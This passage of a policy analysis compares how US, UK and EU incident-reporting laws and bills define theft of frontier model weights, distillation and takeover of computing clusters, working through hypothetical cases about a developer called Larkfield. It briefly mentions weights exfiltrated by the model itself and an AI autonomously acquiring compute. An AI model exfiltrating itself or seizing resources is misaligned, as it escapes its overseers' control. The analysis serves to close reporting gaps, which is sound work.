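Heavy fines make the problem of trivial reports worse. The FRONTIER Act would allow a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and would treat each day as a separate violation, so a cautious lawyer would tell the company to report every doubtful event. The AI Incident Reporting Act has fines of up to $2 million a day, but it also includes protections meant to make reporting less risky for the company. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could use the information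 to respond to the danger, but not to regulate the developer. These protections would encourage honest reports, but they would not reduce the number that officials have to read.

### The case for notice before harm

Under the harm qualifier, a developer's duty to report depends on harm that it usually cannot observe. Suppose a buyer runs Larkfield's weights on a server abroad and uses the model to help make a poison. Larkfield has no logs from that server. If people fell ill, SB 53 would not require a report until the company learned of the illnesses, that an AI model had helped, and that the model was its own.

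The qualifier also undermines SB 53's provision for urgent cases. A developer must warn an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But unless a theft of weights also falls into another category, it becomes a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury, so the urgent warning is not due before then. The FRONTIER Act's similar 24-hour provision could apply as soon as the developer discovers the theft.

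The state laws also leave a gap for financial crime. If a gang used a stolen model to take $400 million from banks and injured nobody, the weights clause would not apply. The category for catastrophic harm would not apply either, because it covers property losses only above $1 billion.

The condition is hard to reconcile with the statute's stated purpose. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature calls timely reporting essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, yet it does not require them to tell the state about a theft that has injured nobody.

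Larkfield could still report the theft voluntarily, but its report might not be exempt from California's public-records law. SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident", and a theft that has hurt nobody is not such an incident. Other exemptions might apply, but a company's lawyers would want to be sure of that before sending details of a security failure to a public body.

The states may receive such reports anyway. All three laws let state agencies accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York requires developers that choose to follow the federal rule to send it copies of the reports that rule requires. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and New York accepted it, the state would learn of thefts that its own definition leaves out. This would work only if Congress left the state laws in force, and the June discussion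 draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Other ways to exclude trivial events

Under SB 1047, an event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, but no harm had to occur. This allows a warning before anyone is hurt, but a security team would have to judge how dangerous a model is within hours of losing it. A developer that has publicly described its model as safe would also have a reason to conclude that the theft had not increased the risk.

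Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, such as the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself. The AI Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The Code therefore goes further on weights than the Act's definition does, but only for companies that sign it.

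A simpler solution is to separate the three acts that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put in one clause. These acts differ in how often they happen innocently and whether the developer can reverse them.

- Exfiltration is rarely innocent, and the owner cannot recall the copy. A developer that finds its weights on an outside server has good reason to report at once.
- Modification can be sabotage, for example if someone retrains a model to obey a secret instruction. But an engineer who installs an update before a manager approves it has also modified the weights without authority. The developer can usually restore a clean copy.
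- Access is the vaguest of the three. It clearly covers a person who opens the file. It may or may not cover an intruder who runs the model on the developer's machines, because the computer reads the weights and the intruder sees only the answers. Neither text defines the word.

The arguments against the harm qualifier are strongest for exfiltration. Some filter is sensible for access and modification, though injury is a poor one. A drafter could require access to be reported only if an outsider gained it or if the person who gained it could have copied the file. That would exclude an engineer who opened the wrong folder from an account that did not allow copying, but include an intruder who had reached the weights and not yet moved them. If lawmakers want to cover someone who takes over the model without copying it, the definition should also mention running the model.

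### Attempts, near misses and vulnerabilities

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions attempts. The FRONTIER Act's weights clause still covers some failed thefts, because a thief who opens the weights file but fails to copy it has already gained unauthorised access. The clause does not cover an intruder whom the developer stops before they reach the weights, so a developer could discover a foreign intelligence service in its network, close to the weights, and have no duty under that clause to tell anyone.

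The AI Incident Reporting Act covers an attempt to take model weights if the developer reasonably assesses that the attempt had a "credible prospect" of obtaining them. A stolen administrator account with access to the storage cluster would probably meet this test, but an email that tries to trick a receptionist into giving up a password probably would not. The drafting needs correcting because the bill refers to weights that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining", without saying who had the prospect. It is also unclear whether the test applies only to attempts or also to unauthorised access and completed theft.

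S. 4656 applies the word "credible" to the evidence of an attempt, whatever the attempt's chance of success. Suppose a program on the internet tries ten thousand common passwords on the server that holds Larkfield's weights, and the server rejects them all. The logs are excellent evidence of an attempt, so the event would count under S. 4656. It would not count under the AI Incident Reporting Act, because the attempt was hopeless. Since such automated attacks are routine, testing whether an attempt could have succeeded seems the better filter. But that test depends on the developer's honesty about its own defences, and a company that overrates its security will dismiss attempts that nearly succeeded.

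S. 4656 also covers "material vulnerabilities" that relate to a theft of weights. A supplier that finds a serious flaw in its own storage system would have a covered incident even if no attacker had used it. This makes sense for a military customer, because the Department of Defense may need to stop using a model before anyone tampers with it. A general reporting law would have less reason to include vulnerabilities. Developers find and fix flaws all the time, and an agency that collected descriptions of the unfixed ones would hold a list of ways to break into frontier laboratories.

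The AI Incident Reporting Act's near-miss clause, which covers dangers that passed only by luck, also applies to thefts. The danger passes by luck if, for example, a contractor stops copying because his drive is full. The clause does not apply if the developer's alarm cuts his connection, because a safeguard has stopped him, but the attempt may still be reportable if it had a credible prospect of success until the alarm went off. The near-miss clause also requires that the event would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, a condition the bill does not attach to thefts and attempts themselves.

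Distinguishing luck from safeguards helps companies learn from incidents, because a near miss that depended on luck reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed. The distinction is less useful for warning other companies. If Larkfield's alarm stops an attacker on Thursday, the attacker may try a competitor on Friday, and the competitor would benefit from a warning just as much as if luck had stopped the first attempt.

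### Two definitions of "model weights"

SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois statute and the FRONTIER Act define a single weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights by what someone could do with them. Its definition covers parameters, numerical values or "other internal artifacts" that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". The definitions section of S. 4656 does not define the term.

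The two definitions give the same answer for a full copy of the current model, but they can differ for a partial copy, an old checkpoint, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned derivative.

Under the numerical definition, copying part of a model may count as taking its weights, because each parameter is a weight and no text sets a minimum number. A lawyer could argue that "the model weights of a frontier model" means the complete set, but the definition is in the singular, which suggests that one weight is enough. Read literally, it covers someone who copies one layer of the model to examine it at home. Under the functional definition, a fragment counts only if it is enough to run the model or substantially reproduce it. This definition fits the danger better, but it allows a patient thief to take the model in pieces, none of which is sufficient alone. Linwei Ding's main series of uploads lasted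 almost a year. A functional definition therefore needs a rule that adds up everything the same person or group has taken.

Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Suppose Larkfield used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total and someone steals the checkpoint from when training was 80% complete. That checkpoint had taken 0.96 × 10^26 operations, just below the threshold for a frontier model. On a strict reading, its parameters are not weights "in a frontier model", even if it performs nearly as well as the finished version. The functional definition works better here, since a late checkpoint may substantially reproduce the model. Whether an early checkpoint meets that definition would depend on how much it could do and how much more training it needed.

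It is unclear whether S. 4656 covers a stolen checkpoint. The bill names "model checkpoints" in its clause on poisoning and unauthorised alteration, but only "model weights" in its clause on theft. A court might infer that Congress meant different things by the two terms.

A thief can compress a model before taking it by rounding its parameters. A trillion parameters fill two terabytes at 16 bits each but only half a terabyte at 4 bits, and the rounded model often performs almost as well. If the thief rounds the parameters inside the developer's network and sends out only the result, the file outside contains different numbers from the original. A defendant could argue that training did not produce those numbers. The argument is weak, and it would not help much under the FRONTIER Act, because the thief had to gain access to the original weights to round them. The functional definition covers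 the compressed copy directly, as long as the copy works.

Because model weights can be compressed, a drafter also should not set the threshold as a share of the file. A rule covering theft of more than half of the bytes would include 1.2 terabytes of fragments that do not run but exclude a complete model compressed to half a terabyte.

A fine-tuned derivative is a model made by training an existing model further, usually for a special task. The numerical definition works well if the developer does the fine-tuning itself, because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act add the computing power used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The position is less clear if a customer fine-tunes a licensed copy and it is stolen. The stolen model still came from a training run above the threshold, but the customer may not be a "frontier developer" with a duty to report, and the original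 developer may not know of the theft. SB 1047 expressly covered the weights of derivatives. The AI Incident Reporting Act would treat a company that substantially modifies a model as a covered developer if the Commerce Secretary determines that the modification brings the model over a threshold.

Some fine-tuning produces a small separate file, often called an adapter, that changes the behaviour of a much larger model. An adapter's numbers are parameters that training has adjusted, so the numerical definition probably includes them. An adapter cannot run on its own, so its theft might not count under the functional definition. But if the larger model is public, the thief can download it and combine the two files.

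The functional definition matches the danger more closely in most of these cases, but it takes longer to apply. Someone has to test whether the stolen part runs, or estimate what it would cost to rebuild the rest, and the developer may not know exactly which part is missing. A security team with a deadline can tell much more quickly that parameters from a listed model have left the network. The numerical definition is therefore better for a reporting duty. It should also cover checkpoints, compressed versions and derivatives, and exempt fragments that are plainly useless. The functional definition suits decisions that allow more time or have more serious consequences, such as a criminal charge.

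### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights through distillation, which involves sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The new model has different parameters, and perhaps a different structure, but it may reproduce much of the original's ability. Developers can also distil their own models, for example to make cheaper versions, so the technique is not improper in itself.

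None of the definitions mentions distillation, and most exclude it, because someone who distils a model by questioning it has not gained access to its numerical parameters or moved any of them out of the network. The functional definition in the AI Incident Reporting Act comes slightly closer to covering distillation, because it includes artifacts from which someone could "substantially reproduce" the model. But those artifacts must be internal, which excludes answers that a company sells to the public. The numerical definition could apply if an attacker used carefully chosen questions to calculate some of the actual parameters, even without copying a file.

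A federal discussion draft from June 2026 lists "model extraction", a security term for rebuilding a model from its inputs and outputs, among the threats that a new Center for AI Standards and Innovation would address. The center would write voluntary guidelines. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not mention extraction, so a developer that discovered an extraction campaign would have no duty to report it under that definition.

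S. 4656 could cover some distillation, though its drafters may not have had it in mind. One clause covers attempts by a foreign adversary to acquire "sensitive information, systems, or intellectual property" related to an AI model, including by deception. A foreign laboratory that opened thousands of accounts under false names to collect a model's answers might fit, if those answers count as intellectual property or sensitive information. The clause would not cover an American competitor that did the same. Another clause covers the discovery of a serious flaw that could permit the unauthorised "extraction" of a model.

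A definition of weight theft should not include distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. The result can be similar, since a rival or a hostile state obtains a capable model at a fraction of the development cost, probably without the original's safeguards. But a business that runs a customer helpline may send a model a million questions a day, and the developer cannot tell from the volume alone whether anyone is training on the answers. Distillation is also gradual, so there is no single moment at which the model is taken. A developer can slow it by closing the accounts involved, whereas nothing the developer does to its own servers will affect a stolen file.

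If lawmakers want developers to report distillation, they should write a separate trigger based on facts developers can see, such as large groups of accounts that use false identities, send coordinated questions and evade usage limits. Breaching a website's terms should not be enough, because the trigger would then be as broad as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act once was.

### A contractor who copies 60%

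Suppose Larkfield hires a contractor to maintain its storage system. He has permission to move weights between the company's servers but not to take them away. He copies 60% of a frontier model's parameters, in their original form, to a personal drive and then stops. Larkfield discovers this the next day. The fragment does not run by itself, and nobody is hurt.

| Text | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
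| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Doubtful | Larkfield would have to find that the copying demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No | No death or bodily injury has resulted |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if Larkfield has signed | Weights have left the company, but the breach must be serious |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | The copied numbers are parameters of a frontier model, and the bill sets no minimum share |
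| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Depends on why he stopped and what he could do with the fragment | 60% may not be "sufficient", but an attempt on the whole model can count |
| S. 4656 (proposed) | A covered incident, if Larkfield supplies a frontier model to the Department of Defense | The bill covers attempts as well as completed thefts |

The AI Incident Reporting Act applies only if the Secretary had already designated Larkfield's model as a covered model. If the contractor wanted the whole file but his drive filled up, Larkfield should report an attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success. If he wanted only the 60% he took, perhaps to study how the model works, he did not attempt to take the rest, and Larkfield would have to decide whether that portion is enough to "substantially reproduce" the model. The answer depends on which parameters he copied. In some models,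 most of the parameters belong to specialised parts that are used only for certain inputs, and a copy that lacked some of those parts might still run with reduced ability. In others, the copy would be useless until someone trained replacements for the missing layers.

Larkfield may not know the contractor's intention for weeks, but the bill requires only a reasonable belief and allows the company to correct its report later. Larkfield would be sensible to report an attempted theft at once.

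The three state laws would require a report only if the fragment later contributed to an injury, for example if someone bought the drive, trained the missing 40% and used the finished model to hurt people. Larkfield would then have to learn of the injury and trace it to the contractor's copy. A court might also have to decide whether the copying had "resulted in" the injury, given how much further work someone else had done.

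If the contractor had instead compressed the whole model to 4 bits per parameter, he would have taken less than half as much data, and the stolen model would probably have worked. The theft would then be reportable under the AI Incident Reporting Act, provided the model was covered, whereas before this was uncertain. It would still be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, and Larkfield would still have nothing to report under SB 53.

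## Defining the takeover of computing infrastructure

A takeover of compute is harder to define than a theft of weights. A theft leaves a copy of a known file where it should not be, but many people legitimately control parts of a large cluster at the same time. The landlord's electricians can cut the power, the operator's administrators can change the settings, and customers can run almost any program on the chips they rent. An intruder does much the same things, and may control only one part of the system, a twentieth of the chips, or all of the chips for ten minutes.

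None of the eight texts compared above for model weights lists a takeover of compute as a separate event, so a developer would have to fit it into another category. The EU's Code of Practice could cover it as a serious cybersecurity breach. The clause on foreign adversaries in S. 4656 mentions "systems", which might include a cluster, but it applies only to military suppliers. The weights clause in the FRONTIER Act would apply if the intruder also accessed the owner's weights, but an intruder who brings her own model would not need to do so.

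The closest wording is in an amendment that Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tabled to a UK cyber-security bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out her "red lines" for AI products, one of which is autonomously "acquiring compute or other resources". But this is a test of a product's capabilities that its maker would have to pass before release, and it would not oblige anyone to report that an AI system or a person had taken over a cluster.

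### Forms of control

| Form of control | What the taker can do | Fact that would mark it | Innocent event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Cut the power or network, remove machines, keep staff out | The operator's staff cannot get in, or chips leave without a work order | A landlord changes the locks in a rent dispute |
| Administrator credentials | Change settings, install software, lock out other administrators | A login or new administrator account that no authorised person recognises | An engineer logs in from a hotel |
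| Job-scheduling system | Decide whose work runs on which chips | Jobs that match no approved project, or approved jobs that lose their place | A manager jumps the queue before a product launch |
| Rented account obtained by fraud | Run programs on the provider's chips | The customer's identity papers or payment details prove false | A customer's card expires |
| Diverted chips | Use the hardware freely, in a place or for a user the export licence did not allow | A serial number or location check puts the chip at the wrong site | A company moves its equipment and forgets to update its records |

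Different people can hold physical and digital control of the same cluster. Soldiers who occupy a machine room can switch the cluster off, but they need passwords to run anything on it. An intruder with the passwords can run any program from another continent, but cannot stop a guard from cutting the power. A definition that required complete control would exclude both cases, so a drafter would do better to list the powers whose seizure counts as a takeover.

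Another amendment on the same list, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, contains a usable definition of "privileged access", which he wrote to exempt help desks and advisers from the bill. The term means access that lets a person "alter the configuration of, install software on, or exercise administrative control over" a customer's systems. Each of these actions leaves a trace that an investigator can look for. The definition would need to cover the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, because someone can divert a large share of a cluster by reordering the queue without altering the configuration or installing software.

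Control of the scheduler may also go unnoticed. Compute is rivalrous, but large clusters often have idle chips, and an intruder who uses only those displaces no other users.

With a fraudulent account, the provider willingly grants access and may be paid for months. With diverted chips, the seller has usually been paid in full, and the buyer has broken only the government's rules. Neither case has an owner who discovers a loss of control and calls the police. A trigger for these two forms therefore has to rely on identity and location checks, while a trigger for the other three can rely on the operator's own alarms.

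### "Data centre incident" in the UK bill

The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the Lords began their committee stage in September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The bill was therefore close to becoming law, though ministers would still need secondary legislation to bring the data-centre duties into force.

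The bill would make data centres an essential service under 2018 regulations that already cover energy, water and transport. According to the government policy paper *Data centres*, the rules would cover a site if its computing equipment draws at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. Assuming that an AI chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, which fits recent hardware, these thresholds correspond to about 700 and 7,000 chips.

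In the Commons committee, the Conservative MP Alison Griffiths objected that "capacity is not the same as criticality", since a large site that holds only backups may matter less than a small one that many services depend on. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted that megawatts were a proxy and said that separate rules on critical suppliers would cover some smaller sites. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the regulator, Ofcom, designate a site of any size if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Neither remedy fits a frontier cluster well, because a developer's training site may have no outside customers. Its failure would then inconvenience only the developer, but a takeover could be very dangerous.

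Operators would have to report a "data centre incident" to Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre, with a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller one within 72 hours. The policy paper defines such an incident by its effects, as one that could have had, has had, is having or is likely to have a significant impact on the systems behind the service, the continuity of the service, or the UK in some other way. Ministers will set out later what makes an impact significant.

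The cause of an incident makes no difference under the UK bill, so Ofcom would receive the same kind of report about overheating as about an armed occupation. The policy paper's main example is a heatwave in July 2022 that shut down two data centres serving a National Health Service trust and disabled most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. By contrast, a definition from the US standards body NIST covers only events that threaten a system "without lawful authority". *Report a NIS incident*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, quotes that definition for comparison. Reports under the UK bill would be a good way to alert officials to a problem in a data centre, but someone would still have to work out whether it was a seizure.

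### Events that "could have had" an impact

The present UK regulations count only events with an actual adverse effect as incidents. The government came to think this too narrow, so the bill extends "incident" to events "capable of having" an adverse effect, and the data-centre definition adds events that "could have had" a significant impact. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists spyware among its examples of what goes unreported under the present rules. An intruder who quietly holds an administrator's password could go unreported for much the same reason.

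Baroness Neville-Jones tabled two amendments to the bill in August 2026. One would have replaced "capable of having" with "likely to have", to match the tests the bill uses elsewhere. The other would have deleted "could have had" from the data-centre definition.

The argument for narrower wording is about volume. TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* records Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks telling MPs that her company's operations centre handles about 90 billion alerts a day. But she objected to the words "likely to have an impact", which she thought could cover a single phishing email, so Baroness Neville-Jones's preferred wording would not have satisfied her. The word "significant" does more to exclude phishing emails than either verb. Narayan told MPs that one witness had thought it exactly right to extend the wording to incidents capable of having an impact.

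The deleted words would matter for takeovers in one kind of case. Suppose an intruder obtains the password for a data centre's cooling controls and could use it to shut down 10,000 chips, but the operator changes the password an hour later. The intrusion had no impact and is now unlikely to have one, but it could have. The operator would report this under the bill as the policy paper describes it, but probably not under the amendment. While the intruder still had the password, the operator might report under either wording, but it would have to guess her intentions to say that an impact was likely. Control is the power to cause effects, and an intruder may hold it for some time before using it, so a definition based on what she could do fits takeovers better than one based on what she will probably do.

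The bill has since moved away from the narrower reading. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in early September that government changes would broaden the reporting test for essential services. By late November, Business Quarter was describing a duty that covers significant incidents even if no service has failed yet.

The government has also shifted on AI. In February, MPs debated amendments that would have made operators say whether a machine-learning system was involved in an incident. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that Narayan refused them because the bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not put one source of risk ahead of others. Five days later, TheyWorkForYou also records, MPs had before them a proposal to name ransomware attacks in the definition of "incident", so the debate did include the idea of naming a particular kind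 of attack. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that in October the government announced plans that included changes to legislation against AI security threats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents occur. The detail is to follow in secondary legislation, where a drafter could still add "loss of control over the systems" to the factors that make an incident significant. Peers have separately proposed powers to shut data centres down, but these concern the response to an incident.

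### Who has to report when the chips are rented

Suppose an intruder obtains an administrator's password for Larkfield's cluster of 10,000 chips. For nine nights she uses 500 of them, eight hours a night, to run a model she stole from another company. Larkfield's own jobs finish slightly late, and she never opens Larkfield's weights.

If Larkfield owns the building, its 14 megawatts put it above both UK limits. The password would have let the intruder stop the whole cluster, so the incident could have had a significant impact and Larkfield should report it. If Larkfield instead rents space in someone else's data centre, as many developers do, the regulated operator is the landlord, whose power and cooling never failed. Gowling WLG's *Regulating Data Centres* points out that the bill's requirements focus on the operator's own networks and systems. The landlord may not know that a tenant's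 password was stolen, and Larkfield would have to report only if the bill regulated it in another capacity, such as a cloud provider.

A cloud company that runs its own data centres may have two duties. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that "cloud computing service" and "data centre service" seem to overlap, and that Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that exist only to support another regulated service. If Parliament agrees, the cloud definition will have to cover takeovers of the hardware as well as failures of the service, or takeovers at the excluded data centres will not be covered.

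The EU's NIS2 directive, its general cyber-security law, has a similar blind spot, because it does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data centre service. For commercial providers, a 2024 implementing regulation lists precise criteria, which Advisera's *Article 8* reproduces. An incident is significant if any one of these is true:

- the data centre's service is completely unavailable
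- its availability is limited for more than an hour
- someone has compromised the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data, apparently with malicious intent
- someone has compromised physical access to the site

The last criterion is the clearest rule in any of these texts for a takeover by physical possession. Officers who occupied a machine room would meet it before they switched anything off. The intruder on Larkfield's cluster is harder to classify if the site belongs to a commercial provider. The building works normally, and it is unclear whether changes to the job queue count as compromising data. However, the regulation's general criteria also cover successful malicious access that could cause severe operational disruption. Access to 10,000 chips with an administrator's password would probably qualify.

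NIS2 is in force, but each member state must also write it into national law, which was due by October 2024. France's National Assembly adopted its version at first reading only on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). A joint committee of both chambers still had to agree on the text. ChannelNews reported earlier that month that the European Commission had asked the EU's Court of Justice to fine France for the delay.

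### American rules on incidents, customers and chips

Once a final rule takes effect, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. CISA, the responsible agency, proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it causes a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, endangers operational systems or disrupts business. Unauthorised access also counts on its own if it came through a cloud provider, another outside host or a compromised supplier. A stolen password is none of these, so Larkfield would have to argue that nine nights of administrator access amounted to a serious loss of confidentiality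 or integrity. That argument is plausible, but lawyers might disagree about it.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that addresses fraudulent accounts. Cloud providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell Commerce when one trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks. The training requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, but the identity checks are based on a separate 2021 order. The checks would give providers evidence of fraud to act on, such as a passport that belongs to someone else. The rule would not cover an American who used false papers unless the papers were foreign.

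The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, has the most exact trigger, and it applies to diverted chips. The bill would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export. An exporter with credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly. Location is easier to establish than a state of mind, but it requires repeated checks, which a buyer can obstruct by keeping the chips offline. The bill does not cover chips that never leave the United States.

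The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still before Congress in June. If Larkfield's intruder were abroad and had no licence, the Act could make her use of the chips an export violation. It would apply equally to a foreign company that paid its bills and gave its true name, so officials could not use it to determine whether anyone had taken over the compute.

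| Rule | Nearest event it covers | Larkfield's intruder on 500 chips | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber-security bill | Data centre incident | Reportable if Larkfield owns the site; doubtful if it rents | Back before the Lords on 7 December 2026 |
| NIS2 (EU) | Significant incident, including compromised physical access | Probably reportable by a commercial provider, not for an in-house site | In force; French law incomplete in November 2026 |
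| CIRCIA (US) | Substantial cyber incident | Arguable | Final rule missed its October 2025 deadline |
| Customer identification (US) | False identity of a foreign customer | No; she opened no account | Proposed in January 2024 |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Chip in the wrong place or hands, or tampered with | No; the chips did not move | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act (US) | Unlicensed foreign use of controlled chips | A possible violation if she is abroad, with no report due | Passed the House in January 2026 |

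### How long a taker needs the chips

Drafters who want a numerical threshold may reuse the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, but seized chips could run for weeks or months before reaching it. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what recent hardware achieves in large training runs. Then 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it takes about 290 days.

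By contrast, a thief can run a stolen model as soon as the weights are loaded. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 trillion operations to produce one. Chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one. If they reach a tenth of their training rate, each chip produces about 20 tokens a second.

| Chips | Power at 1.4 kW per chip | Time to train with 10^26 operations | Output of the stolen model |
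|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 2 million tokens a second |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 290 days | 200,000 tokens a second |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | 20,000 tokens a second |
| 8 | 11 kW | 990 years | 160 tokens a second |

The bottom row describes a single server. Its eight chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model once the thief has compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. At 160 tokens a second, the server would write about ten million words a day, which is ample for a person who wants help with cyber attacks. It would never come near a threshold based on training compute, because even 1,000 chips running the model continuously would take 79 years to perform 10^26 operations.

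Training that starts from a stolen model is also quick. If removing the model's safeguards took 10^23 operations, which is a thousandth of the frontier threshold, a thief with 1,000 chips could finish in three days. Someone who seized 100,000 chips during a training run that was 90% complete could also finish that run in three days. Under a rule that counted only the operations since the takeover, the total would be a tenth of the threshold.

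A trigger based on training volume applies only to someone who seizes computing infrastructure to train a frontier model from scratch. That person would need an enormous cluster for weeks, and its owner would almost certainly notice the seizure within hours.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold based on the number of chips is easy to apply because operators know what they own. However, someone seizing compute can stay below it by spreading the work across several providers, each of which sees only a small customer. The threshold also becomes outdated as chips improve, as the 1991 definition of a supercomputer did, so an agency would have to revise it or convert every chip into a standard unit. Otherwise, an intrusion into a cluster of obsolete chips would be classified the same way as an intrusion into a new cluster with as many chips.

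An intruder on the cluster cannot easily alter power readings, because the meter belongs to the building or the utility. But Larkfield's intruder used at most 0.7 of the site's 14 megawatts, and if her jobs had displaced Larkfield's own, the meter would have shown no change. A hall full of ordinary storage servers may also draw as much power as one full of AI chips. Power is suitable for deciding in advance which sites have duties, as the UK bill does, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone has taken a site over.

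Counting operations involves a delay, and the records are usually stored on the cluster that the taker controls. A cloud provider that could not see inside its customers' programs would have to estimate operations from the number of chips and the hours they ran. By that estimate, a weather service that rented 10,000 chips for a year would pass 10^26 operations without training a language model.

A minimum duration, such as an hour, excludes brief mistakes and tests. It also excludes an intruder who takes over the cluster for 50 minutes every night, unless the rule adds the periods together. Even then, the rule applies too late if the intruder copies the weights during the first 50 minutes. False alarms occur when paperwork is out of date, for example when an engineer's permission expires on Friday and they keep working until Monday.

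Multiplying chips by hours deals with several of these weaknesses. Suppose a rule requires a report once an unauthorised person has had 24,000 chip-hours within 30 days, equal to 1,000 chips for a day. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $48,000 of computing. The 24,000 limit is only an illustration, and nobody has published evidence for any particular number. Larkfield's intruder used 4,000 chip-hours a night, so she would reach the limit at the end of the sixth night. But her password let her control all 10,000 chips. If the rule counted the chips she could have used, she would reach the limit within two and a half hours on the first night.

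Counting the capacity a taker controlled is therefore better than counting what she used, for the same reason that "could have had" suits takeovers better than "likely to have". Control is also easier to establish, because an investigator can check what an account was permitted to do without reconstructing everything it did. This approach produces more reports about stolen passwords that nobody exploited, but the minimum cluster size limits their number.

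A chip-hour threshold should not apply where the cluster stores frontier weights or where the intruder is running a frontier model on it. One eight-chip server would take 125 days to use 24,000 chip-hours, and by then a stolen model could have written more than a billion words. Even with this exception, a thief who runs the model on eight chips she rents in her own name and pays for has not taken over anyone's compute, so only a rule on the theft of weights can cover her.

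## Deciding whose control is unauthorised

When weights leave a network, the logs usually record what moved and which account moved it, but they do not record whether the account's holder had the right to move it. Larkfield's engineer may say that her manager asked for a copy. A chief executive may say that he decides what the company's cluster is for, and a ministry may produce an emergency decree. None of them disputes what happened, so a real case will most likely depend on whether they had the authority they claim. The federal bills on frontier AI give little help, because they rely on "unauthorized" and "authorization" without defining either.

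### What computer-crime law means by authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers both outsiders and insiders. An outsider with a stolen password accesses a computer "without authorization". An insider "exceeds authorized access" if she uses a valid login to obtain or alter information when she is not entitled to do so. Prosecutors and some courts once applied the second phrase to anyone who used permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

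The US Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database in return for about $5,000, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his access, because his login entitled him to search that database, whatever his reason. It compared each file, folder or database to a gate that is either open or closed to a given user.

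Whether Larkfield's engineer broke the Act therefore depends on how Larkfield arranged its storage. She probably did not break it if her login opened the folder that held the weights and only the staff handbook forbade downloading. She did break it if her login only let her send questions to the model and she reached the weights through a colleague's account. The Court left open whether a contract or written policy can restrict access that the software allows, so Larkfield could not count on its handbook. It could still turn to trade-secret law, under which a valid login is no defence.

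Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the user is not entitled to control access of that kind and lacks consent from someone who is. In 1999 the House of Lords applied this test to an American Express employee who had viewed customer accounts outside those assigned to her, and found her access unauthorised even though the computer allowed it. This suits model weights better than a test based on technical barriers, since it does not depend on how carefully a company configured its folders, but it works only if everyone knows who may give consent.

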